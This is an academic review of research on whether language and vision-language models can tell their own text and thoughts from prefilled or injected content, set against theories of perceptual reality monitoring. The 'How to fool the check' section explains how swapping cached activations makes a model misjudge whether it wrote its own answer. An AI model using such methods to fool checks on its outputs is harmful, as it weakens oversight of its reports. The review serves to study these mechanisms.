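A person taking this test normally can't look back at the earlier pairs, but a language model can, because earlier messages stay in its prompt unless the conversation exceeds a length limit. The model writes the second word in both conditions, so it can't just check whose turn the word appears in, but it can check whether the user's message already contained the word. Any person or other model with the same transcript could do the same.

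Looking up the source in a transcript doesn't seem to be monitoring in PRM's sense, because PRM's discriminator has no such record to consult. A model can identify the origin of words this way whether or not it has a mechanism for sorting its own internal states. Llama 3.3's good scores may therefore show only that it reads long conversations well. The other models' poor scores don't show that they lack an inner monitor, but they do show that users shouldn't rely on these models to remember who said what.

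Researchers can rule out this kind of lookup by prefilling, which means writing words into the model's own turn, where nothing in the transcript marks them as foreign. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefilling to ask models whether earlier replies came from "me" or "not me". When the inserted text argued against a preference it had consistently expressed, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on how the researchers made them, and never flagged its own text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on inserted and genuine text, was therefore 55% to 68%.

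The text itself still contains clues, however. A mismatch in style made models more likely to identify a reply as not their own, and stray formatting marks also changed their answers. In records of programming work, some models were more likely to identify successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Their answers therefore depended partly on correctness, which a test of origin is supposed to keep separate from origin.

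### A word placed in the model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) held the text fixed and changed only the model's internal state. The experiment used nine released Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.1, and variants trained to refuse less. The prompt showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread" after a sentence about a painting on a wall. The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

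Lindsey then ran the same conversation with *concept injection*. To get a direction that stands for bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for requests about 100 other words. In symbols,

$$v_c = h_c - \bar{h}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the direction for concept $c$, $h$ is the model's normal activation at some point in the conversation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lindsey added the direction for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared in its reply. The model now tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason why it had thought of bread.

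Lindsey measured this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, counting how often the model disowned the word. Injecting the matching concept lowered this rate in a range of layers around the middle of the network, with the largest effect slightly past halfway. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, though many of the other models showed some. Three controls narrow down the explanation:

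- Lindsey injected the direction for a random other word, to check that the effect depended on a match with the word in the reply and not on the disturbance alone.
- Injecting the matching concept *after* the reply, while the model read the question about it, didn't have a similar effect.
- Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten its reading of the text.

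The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so a model that relied only on the transcript should have given the same answer both times. Lindsey concludes that the model compares the word in its reply with its earlier activations, which contain something like a prediction of what it was going to say.

A less interesting possibility is that injecting "bread" makes the model interpret the sentence as having something to do with bread, so that "bread" would be a reasonable reply to it. The model's ability to copy the sentence shows that the wording survived, but the sentence's associations may have changed. Lindsey partly allows for this, describing a spectrum between working out afresh what the reply would have been and consulting a stored intention. In either case the answer depends on an earlier internal state, which the word-pair test could not show.

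### How to fool the check

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for the stored intention in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers asked the model to think of a food and explain what made it interesting, and then to report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Models trained as chatbots tend to choose a topic before they write the first word, so the researchers looked for the intention in the cached results for the user's message. They replaced these with the cached results for a request to describe haggis.

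| Who began the answer | Plan stored with the user's message | The model's verdict | Correct about origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, on a food it chose | Its own | Not prefilled | Yes |
| The model, on a food it chose | Haggis, after the swap | Prefilled | No |
| The experimenter, on haggis | The model's own | Prefilled | Yes |
| The experimenter, on haggis | Haggis, after the swap | Not prefilled | No |

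The swap could make the model judge its own answer to be prefilled in all eight subject areas tested. It could also make the model accept a prefilled answer as its own in all five areas where it reliably noticed short prefills. In four of those five, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell below 0.01. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. That was too late to affect anything the model had worked out while writing, so it must have made the comparison when it needed to report the result.

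This check tests whether the text agrees with the model's plan, which can differ from whether the model wrote it, even when nobody has tampered with the activations. If a user happened to prefill exactly the word that the model was going to write, the check should accept it as the model's own. The check might also reject a word that the model did produce, because the program that picks each token sometimes picks an unlikely one that the model hadn't planned. Like a faithfulness score, the check will usually be right about origin, but it makes mistakes in cases like these.

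Models also react differently to their own text, but they don't seem to use this evidence when asked whether they wrote something. When five models read their own and one another's answers, each was least uncertain about the next word in its own. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (weights) and clear in those with about 70 billion. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of it to an internal measure of how surprising each incoming word is. But when they applied only the part of the cache swap that involved surprise and uncertainty, the verdict on prefilling didn't change. The remaining part changed it as much as the full swap did.

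### Can a model notice an injected thought?

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own words. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

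An injected concept has a cause outside the model but doesn't arrive through the input, so it resembles the injected noise that made Rahnev and colleagues' participants more confident in what they saw. A model that reports interference with its processing would be doing better than those participants, if the report tracks the interference.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither reported an injection when there was none. With an injection, Qwen reported one in 4% to 54% of trials with a usable answer, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Its wrong answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than right ones, which sometimes came more than 40 words in. At some later layers, stopping the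 injection before the reply began left the detection rate about the same, but the concept appeared in replies far less often.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Continued injection then pushes the model towards talking about what was injected, which leads it to name the concept. They still call the detection introspection, and compare it with a well-known view in psychology that people notice something about their own thinking and then make up the details.

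The controls make even the detection look less reliable. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often than it made any of these other claims at that layer, so there seems to be a real effect beyond a general tendency to say yes to strange questions.

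### Unusual, or unusual because of an injection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials in Lindsey's design, so a model could score well by detecting anything odd. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt said the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers offered three answers (a manipulation of the text, a manipulation of the activations, or neither), Llama was close to chance and favoured the activations, while Qwen mostly chose neither.

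This criticism bears most directly on origin, since a monitor of origin has to distinguish what came through the input from what didn't. But the instruction to be obsessed was in the prompt, so a model could have answered correctly just by reading it. The models failed anyway, which suggests that they may not have understood what the options meant. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test isn't good evidence that models can introspect, but they don't conclude that models can't.

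They make the same kind of objection to a test in which models predicted whether they would follow a stored fact or a conflicting one in the prompt. Classifiers that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. The models might have based their predictions on how familiar the names were rather than on any internal conflict.

Singh and colleagues also require more than an accurate report for introspection. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of activity passed a threshold might be very reliable, but they would not call it introspective, because nothing in the program represents its own state *as* a state. By that standard, comparing a signal with a noise criterion wouldn't be enough for PRM's discriminator, though Michel's pointer and verdict might be. Singh and colleagues separate this issue from source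 monitoring. A system might represent its own states without identifying their source, or identify their source without representing them as states.

### The case that something more than a bias is involved

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) looks inside Gemma3-27B for the cause of the reports. It finds features that promote the answer "no" by default, and earlier features that suppress these "no" features in response to an injection. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a common set of "no" features.

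They also tested whether some concepts simply push the model towards "yes". If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, injecting concept A minus concept B might trigger detection, or B minus A might, but not both. Both triggered it in 23% of the pairs they made from easily detected concepts. A bias towards "yes" may still contribute, since swapping concepts' components along the most relevant direction changed detection rates a lot.

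The ability also depends on training. Before chatbot training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo, false reports fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. But chatbot training may hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7%.

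Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found similar signs of hidden detection in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation with fixed wording, then stopped the injection before asking about it. By default, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. After the model read a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The signal was much stronger in the later middle layers than in the final answer.

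They also asked which of nine concepts they had injected, and measured the *mutual information* between the injected concept $X$ and the model's choice $Y$,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is 0 if the choice reveals nothing and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if it always reveals the concept. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. This seems to contradict the claim that detection is blind to content. Lederman and Mahowald argue that results like these show only that the effects of an injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. Another of their results suggests that the model didn't know what had happened to it. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as retraining worked about as well as the accurate description.

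*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) set a harder question. The prompt contained ten labelled words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none", and only its first token counted. Three small models named the right position 44%, 54% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. A general bias towards "yes" can't explain this accuracy. However, the researchers chose concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, and the weakest model raised false alarms on 37% of trials without an injection.

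Some attention heads affected whether the model reported any change, and one or two others affected which position it named. This is a little like the split between verdict and pointer in Michel's account. A model could point to the disturbed state without being able to identify the concept as bread.

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly in one's own processing is a kind of introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. That seems a reasonable use of the word, but a monitor of origin must do more than detect that something is unusual. One of their controls comes closer to testing this. When they wrote the concept's name at a position in the list instead of injecting it, the models rarely picked out that position. But one more word in a list of ten unrelated words isn't odd,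 so an anomaly detector wouldn't have picked it out either. A better test would put one anomaly in the text and an equally strong one in the activations at another position, then ask the model which was which.

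## Telling a seen object from an injected thought

Vision-language models allow a test close to this one, because a picture and an injection can supply different content at the same time. An encoder turns the picture into tokens, which a language model processes alongside the words. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed six such models a picture, added a concept to their activations, and asked what they saw and what thought, if any, someone had injected. This is the closest experiment on language models to the task of PRM's monitor.

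### A picture and a thought

The researchers told the model in the prompt that an experimenter would inject "thoughts" into its network on some trials, and that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then named the main object in the image in one word, answered yes or no to whether it had received an injected thought, and named that thought in one word. In one trial, the image showed a laptop and the researchers injected "airplane". Gemma-3-27B, the study's main model, correctly answered "laptop", "yes" and "airplane".

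The researchers made the direction for each concept much as Lindsey had, but scaled it to the activation they were changing:

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\,\lVert h_t\rVert\,\hat{v}_c$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\lVert h_t\rVert$ is its length, $\hat{v}_c$ is the unit vector for concept $c$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation. Without this scaling, adding the same multiple of the raw concept vector would disturb some layers far more than others, because Gemma's raw vectors grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41.

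The researchers injected a thought by adding the vector at the tokens that open the model's reply and at every token it then wrote. The injected concept was therefore absent while the model processed the picture and the question. In the basic condition, the picture was plain grey. In *conflict* trials, it showed a different object from the injected one. Control trials had either no injection or a random direction of the same relative strength.

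An answer counted as *clean* only if the model reported an injection, named the concept as the thought, and did not name it as the visible object, so the measure scores content and origin together. The researchers used 50 concepts to choose the best layer and injection strength for each model and held back another 100.

### One model that could name the thought

At its best setting, layer 37 of 62 with $\alpha = 0.2$, Gemma reported an injection in 44.7% of trials with a grey picture and gave a clean answer in 34.7%. The rate of clean answers on the held-back concepts was 33.0%. When nothing was injected, Gemma reported an injection in 3 of 972 trials (0.3%), and random directions never produced a report.

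Injecting "airplane" might make a model output "airplane" even if it doesn't detect the injection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the injection with a prompt that didn't mention thoughts and asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact word in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about thoughts. (The 34.7% comes from a looser match by meaning, which accepts some associations, such as "loyalty" for a dog.) None of the injections changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated questions, so they didn't simply make Gemma agree with everything.

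None of the other five models named the concept more often than steering alone could explain, though the control for this couldn't be run on LLaVA because its answers didn't follow the prompt's format. The table gives percentages of the trials that used a grey picture.

| Model | Reports an injection | Clean answer, exact word | Exact word from steering alone | Names the concept as visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
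| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 5.3 | – | 48.7 |

Qwen3-VL-8B reported injections more often than Gemma but could rarely name the injected thought, much like the text models that Lederman and Mahowald tested. The evidence that a vision-language model can recognise an injected thought therefore comes only from Gemma.

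### Right content, wrong source

Gemma named the injected concept as the visible object in 22.7% of trials at its best setting, although only grey was visible. In these answers, Gemma got the content right but its origin wrong. The error became more common as the injected signal grew stronger, rising from 0% of trials at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 51% at $\alpha = 0.4$.

Dijkstra and Fleming found that people make a similar mistake when their imagery is vivid, but people produce their own imagery, whereas an experimenter put the concept into Gemma. Injection strengths of 0.4 and above can also make Gemma break the answer format, so some of the change may reflect damage. The prompt also asked for the visible object before it asked about thoughts, so a strong push towards saying "airplane" might have shown up in the first answer. The order can't explain everything, because Gemma still named the concept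 as visible in 17% of trials when that question came last.

A closer parallel would be to have the model imagine an object and then ask it what it sees. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did something like the first step. They told Gemma either to imagine an object or not to think about it while it wrote a fixed sentence about a picture of something else. For 95% to 99% of concepts, Gemma's activations in the later layers were closer to the object's direction when it was told to imagine the object than when it was told not to think about it.

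The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Removing the sentence stating that an injected thought is separate from the image reduced clean answers to 10.0%, and Gemma named the concept as visible in 65% of trials. Clean answers fell to zero when the prompt asked about the injection before the visible object, or when it used an introduction adapted from Lindsey's. The injection, and therefore its causal origin, was the same under every prompt. Dijkstra and colleagues expect human monitoring to adjust to the task as well, but removing one sentence of instructions nearly tripled the share of injected concepts that Gemma reported as seen.

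Putting a real object in the picture nearly eliminated Gemma's correct reports of injected thoughts. In conflict trials, its clean answers fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, and it reported any injection in only 15.3% of trials. Photographs had the same effect. Injection at layer 33 was more robust, and Gemma named both the visible object and the thought correctly in about 9% of those trials. In LLaVA, by contrast, a visible object raised clean answers from 6.7% to 16.0%.

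With one paraphrase of the prompt, Gemma also reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects, although nobody had injected one. It named associations such as "temptation" for an apple. Gemma was wrong about the injection, but it may have been right that "temptation" wasn't in the picture. None of the three answers covers a thought that the model had by itself, which is the kind that PRM's monitor mainly has to deal with.

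### Concepts that enter through the picture

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also injected concepts at the tokens that carry the picture, using visual directions made from the model's activations while it processed pictures of each object. When they injected these directions in layer 21, Gemma named the concept as visible in 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. Random directions at the same tokens, at a higher strength, led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials. Gemma could therefore detect a disturbance at these tokens, but it mostly treated a meaningful one as part of the picture.

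It is hard to see how a monitor with access only to those tokens could avoid this mistake. The case resembles Grice's clock, where an expert stimulates the cortex to produce the impression of a clock. The activations represent a pizza much as they would if the picture showed one, but they would do so whatever the picture showed. The effect is not confined to Gemma. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a direction for a colour can change the colour that several models give for objects in real photographs.

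Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, investigated how models tell a picture from other input. They gave 11 models a photograph with a caption that described a different scene, then asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. Their score, *selectivity*, uses only answers that clearly came from one of the two:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{requested}} - N_{\text{other}}}{N_{\text{requested}} + N_{\text{other}}}$$

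The score is 1 if a model always answers from the requested source and −1 if it always answers from the other source. Ten of the models scored above zero, with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B close to 1.

Many of these models receive special tokens that mark where the image begins and ends, while the word "Caption:" introduces the text. Hua and colleagues removed or swapped these markers in three of the best models. If the models had relied only on the markers, swapping them would have reversed the answers, but selectivity fell and stayed above zero. Answers about the image hardly changed, while answers about the caption fell to around chance. The models seem to recognise image tokens largely by the tokens' own properties, whereas a sentence has no property that makes it a caption. This may be why Gemma mistakes a visual direction injected at the image tokens for part of the picture.

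Hua and colleagues also trained vectors to reverse the answers. Adding them at the markers pushed Qwen2.5-VL-32B's selectivity close to −1 in early and middle layers. The photograph and the caption both come from outside the model, so PRM's discriminator wouldn't need to tell them apart. But the test scores source separately from truth. A model that answers from the caption when asked about the image is wrong even if it repeats the caption perfectly.

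### Withheld reports and mistaken sources

If Gemma doesn't report an injected thought, the concept may still be available to it, or it may have attributed the concept to the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues separated these possibilities with a second direction, which makes Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an injection. To find it, they split trials that all contained an injection by whether Gemma leaned towards "yes" or "no", and took the difference between the two halves' average activations. They then added this direction in layer 45 on trials with new concepts.

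With the prompt that asked about the injection first, this push raised clean answers from zero to 38.7%. A push towards "yes" doesn't supply the right word, so the concept must already have been available. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey's, the push raised "yes" answers to 39% but clean answers only to 2.7%, and Gemma still named the concept as visible in 49% of trials. In that case, the problem seems to be that Gemma attributes the concept to the wrong source. The method is rough, however, because with the standard prompt the same push produced false alarms on up to 83% of pictures without an injection.

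Another experiment found where in the network a visible object interferes. The researchers replaced the activations for a picture of an object with those for the grey picture, starting at different layers. Starting at layer 5 or 15 restored clean answers to about 33%. Starting at layer 25 or later left them below 3%, and Gemma named the injected concept as visible in 69% to 77% of trials. Perhaps the network has detected by layer 25 that the picture contains an object, and the injection then determines which object Gemma reports, but the researchers did not measure this directly.

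Gemma also seems to use the picture to judge what it meant to say. The researchers filled in its answer about the picture's main object, then asked whether it had intended that answer. It accepted the correct word in 97% of trials and rejected an unrelated word in 99%, although the researchers had written both. Injecting the unrelated word beforehand hardly made Gemma more likely to accept it, unlike in Lindsey's text experiment. Gemma would probably have chosen the correct word anyway, so accepting it wasn't clearly a mistake. But the test shows how a model can judge where an answer came from by whether it matches the facts.

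These errors also occur when the prompt doesn't mention thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma to caption 108 photographs while they injected an object that was not in them. Without the injection, no caption mentioned the object. Injecting it as a thought put it in 5% of captions at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 42% at $\alpha = 0.4$, and injecting a visual direction at the image tokens put it in 87%. When the researchers asked whether the object was in the photograph, Gemma said yes 12% to 19% of the time, up from 7%, and unrelated or random directions had a similar effect. A test that used only yes/no questions would therefore have missed most of the problem. Because injection is artificial, the captions show one way a model could come to describe absent objects, but not how often this happens in normal use.

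### When the thought matches the picture

In all these trials, the injected concept was absent from the picture. Whenever Gemma reported seeing it, the report was false and wrong about origin, so scoring the reports on truth would have caught the same errors. To separate truth from origin, an experimenter can inject "dog" while the picture shows a dog. The report "I see a dog" is then true, but it could have come from the picture, the injection or both.

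Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran trials like this and describe them in one paragraph of an appendix. Gemma reported seeing the object in 87% to 99% of trials. It reported the object as both seen and thought in 9% to 13% of trials when the thought was injected at layer 33, and in about 1% at layer 37. The researchers conclude that "perception absorbs the thought" when the picture and the thought match. But when the picture showed a different object, Gemma named both correctly in only 8.7% of trials at layer 33 and 2.7% at layer 37. Matching thoughts therefore seem to go unreported about as often as other thoughts, and the presence of any visible object might explain both results.

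The study's main score would also give the wrong result here. The answers "dog", "yes" and "dog" are all correct, but the score would not count them as clean because the injected concept is also the visible object.

Another problem is that the pictures were too clear. Gemma named 147 of the 150 objects correctly without an injection, which left almost no room for an injection to add anything. Dijkstra and Fleming's grating, by contrast, was at the limit of visibility. Suppose researchers blurred the pictures until Gemma recognised only 30% of them. With a grey picture, an injection made Gemma report the concept as seen in about 23% of trials. If the picture and the injection worked independently, together they should produce the report in

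$$1 - (1 - 0.30)(1 - 0.23) \approx 46\%$$

of trials. A much higher rate would suggest that Gemma combines the two signals before it decides, as people seem to.

Researchers could also investigate individual reports. At the settings used for most of this study, Gemma always gives the same answer to the same input, so they could repeat a trial once without the injection and once with a grey picture. Suppose the original report was "I see a dog":

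| Picture alone gives "dog" | Injection alone gives "dog" | Where the report came from |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The picture was enough |
| No | Yes | The injection was enough |
| Yes | Yes | Either would have been enough |
| No | No | It took both |

The report is true in all four rows. In the third row, even these extra runs can't show how much each source contributed, because each could have acted as a backup for the other.

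### True answers that owe little to the picture

Stored knowledge can act like an injected thought. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Five leading models of the time identified and counted everything correctly in the original pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was only 17%, and about 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. Their accuracy on three-legged birds was about 1%.

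So when these models correctly answered that an ordinary chicken had two legs, they had probably recognised the chicken from the picture but taken the number from memory. More recent models also answer from memory. According to *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 15% of altered pictures and gave the usual number in 84.5%.

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra leg gets lost before the model answers, using three small models that almost always failed on such pictures. They trained a decoder to redraw pictures from the final layer's activations at the image tokens, using only ordinary photographs so that the decoder couldn't learn to add legs. In 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures, people counted the altered number of legs. The information had therefore survived to the final layer, even though the models' answers didn't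 reflect it. So finding a picture's content inside a model doesn't show that the model's answer came from it.

The cases are even clearer when there is no picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models about pictures without supplying any, and the models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept about 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without any pictures. When the researchers told one of the four, GPT-5.1, that there was no picture and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they let it assume there was one.

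Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its correct answers resemble the hallucinated dagger that happens to match a real one, except that clues in the questions, not just luck, produced the match.

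## Whether a factuality classifier could be the monitor the theory describes

A *factuality classifier* is a detector trained or scored on whether a model's statements are true. A perfect one would pass the text-only model's correct answers about chest X-rays, even though the model had no X-rays. If a factuality classifier were connected to the rest of a system, so that its verdicts shaped what the system believed, would it be the discriminator that PRM describes? Lau and Michel have described a machine that they think might qualify, so we can compare the classifier with that.

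### A robot with an urge to believe

The robot comes from Lau's 2022 book, and Michel develops it further. It has colour sensors, which noise sometimes activates, and a general system for forming beliefs rationally. When the discriminator points to sensor activity and marks it as reflecting the world, the robot becomes strongly disposed to believe that the corresponding colour is in front of it. Michel imagines that the robot could know nothing red is there and report, "I still have the urge to believe that there's something red". If someone stopped the discriminator from detecting certain signals, the robot would form no perceptual beliefs from them.

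If the robot's red and blue signals are almost the same, the discriminator points to one address for both. The robot then forms the same belief whichever colour is present, even if it knows that the surfaces differ. This part of the example relies on *quality space theory*, which holds that red and green look different to people because people can tell them apart, not the other way round. PRM is compatible with other accounts of how experiences feel.

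Michel suggests that such a robot is as good a guess as any about what a conscious artificial system would be like. But the description doesn't specify how the robot's discriminator was trained or set. It might have trained on labels for origin or for truth, or an engineer might have set its noise threshold by hand.

### The discriminator that inspired PRM

In *The consciousness battle*, a Big Think essay for general readers, Lau explains the generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, makes pictures of cats, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real pictures. The labels are explicit and depend only on where a picture came from. A generated picture is labelled fake even if it shows a cat exactly as cats are. Nobody vanishes in a magician's vanishing act, but an untouched photograph of one is still labelled real. The standard is less clear in Lau's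 account of the brain. The brain has to work out whether the cause of a signal is internal or external, but the discriminator decides whether the signal "truthfully reflects the state of the world right now".

Gershman's *The Generative Adversarial Brain* uses a version in which the discriminator receives data $x$ together with an interpretation $z$, such as an image and "cat". In a real pair, the data come from the senses and the network infers the interpretation. In a generated pair, the network starts with an interpretation and makes up data to fit it. Write $q(x,z)$ for how common a pair is among the real ones and $p(x,z)$ for how common it is among the generated ones. The two networks train on

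$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log D(x,z)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\left(1 - D(x,z)\right)\right],$$

so the discriminator $D$ learns to give real pairs high scores and generated pairs low ones, while the generator $G$ learns to make this difficult. Against a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives the score

$$D^*(x,z) = \frac{q(x,z)}{q(x,z) + p(x,z)}.$$

A pair that is four times as common among the real pairs as among the generated ones scores 0.8, whether the copy being scored is real or generated. If the generator becomes perfect, every pair scores 0.5. So even a discriminator with flawless origin labels and unlimited training only estimates how often samples like a given one come from outside, rather than detecting where that individual sample came from.

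In a GAN, the discriminator's verdict trains the generator, and the GAN has no beliefs for it to affect. Gershman proposes that in the brain the verdict determines what people experience as real.

### Where a brain would get its labels

An engineer knows which pictures the generator made, but Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, object that a brain has nobody to supply this kind of information. Assuming otherwise comes close to assuming a homunculus, a little person inside the head who already knows which neural activity represents the outside world.

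Sleep might provide the labels. *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (2021) proposes a model in which the discriminator learns to output "external" during waking and "internal" during REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams. This needs no homunculus, but it labels whole periods rather than individual signals. A daydream that reached the discriminator during learning would presumably be mislabeled "external" because the person is awake.

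Kawato and Cortese do without origin labels altogether. In their model, the brain has many modules, each with a pair of models. In vision, one model works up from the senses to an interpretation, and the other works down from an interpretation to what the senses should be receiving. The error of module $i$ is

$$e_i^2 = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + w\,\delta_i^2,$$

where $x_i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ are the results of the two models, $\delta_i$ is the error in predicting reward, and $w$ is a weight. A network in the prefrontal cortex turns these errors into *responsibility signals*, which are large for modules with small errors, and calculates their entropy:

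$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(-e_i^2/\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-e_j^2/\sigma^2)}, \qquad S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i.$$

At higher levels, the brain also multiplies $\lambda_i$ by a learned estimate of which modules are likely to suit the situation. The person becomes conscious of a module's content when the entropy $S$ is low and that module's responsibility is high. If one of four modules has a responsibility of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, $S$ is about 0.17. If all four have 0.25, $S$ is about 1.39. Kawato and Cortese compare low entropy to a GAN discriminator's output of "real" and high entropy to an output of "artificial".

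The comparison is imperfect because adding the same amount to every module's squared error leaves the responsibilities unchanged. So when $S$ is low, one module fits much better than the rest but may still fit poorly.

The model does explain a result that is hard to explain with a monitor of signal strength alone. In decoded neurofeedback, experimenters reward people for producing a certain pattern of brain activity without telling them what it represents. The pattern can be strong enough to change their behaviour, yet they remain unaware of what it represents. Kawato and Cortese argue that this happens because nothing in the senses or the task matches the pattern, so the upward and downward models don't agree.

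Truth labels also look less foreign to the brain if it learns reality monitoring from reward, because the results of its actions would give it a teaching signal closer to truth than to causal origin. Someone who reaches for a cup they are only imagining grasps air. This is evidence that no cup is there, but not direct evidence of what caused them to represent one. If they hallucinated a cup where there happened to be a real one, they would pick it up and get no error signal. Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, describe the network as monitoring "the accuracy of one's mental states" as well as distinguishing those states from external reality.

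| | Colour-sensing robot | GAN discriminator | Kawato and Cortese's network | Factuality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Activity of the colour sensors | Data, in Gershman's version with an interpretation | Mismatches between paired models, and reward errors | Usually a model's activations as it processes a statement |
| **Training label** | None specified | Real or generated | None from outside; the errors themselves do the teaching | True or false |
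| **Feature used** | Mainly strength relative to noise | Whatever separates real samples from generated ones | How much better one module fits than the rest | Often recall or the difficulty of the question |
| **Output** | A pointer and a verdict | A probability that the sample is real | Responsibility signals and their entropy | A score for truth |
| **Effect on belief** | A lasting urge to believe | None in a GAN, where the score trains the generator | Selects the modules that guide perception, action and learning | None until somebody connects it to something |

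### What a perfect truth detector would get wrong

If a perfect detector of truth replaced a person's discriminator, it would reject the apparent difference in length between the Müller-Lyer lines, so the lines should stop looking unequal. It would also accept a hallucinated dagger that matched a real one. Further training would not change this, because the detector would already be correctly judging the content to be true.

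A truth detector would also let through, as perception, too much that people merely know. Gershman discusses a person in a room with patterned wallpaper, who has the impression of seeing the pattern in detail at the edge of their vision, where the eye picks up little detail. They don't seem to see the wallpaper behind their head, though they may be very confident it is there. If their perceptual system represented that wallpaper, a truth detector would pass it, and they would seem to see it. In Gershman's account, the brain's simulations of peripheral vision are good enough to get past the discriminator, but its simulations of what lies outside the visual field are not.

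Another objection concerns the stubbornness of perception, which Lau contrasts with ordinary reasoning. Someone who hears from five friends that it is raining will probably dismiss one weather website that disagrees. But a vanishing magician still appears to vanish, whatever the audience knows about magic. According to Phillips and Brown, Lau calls this tendency of perceptions to be believed their "assertoric force", which people must actively inhibit when they know a perception is false.

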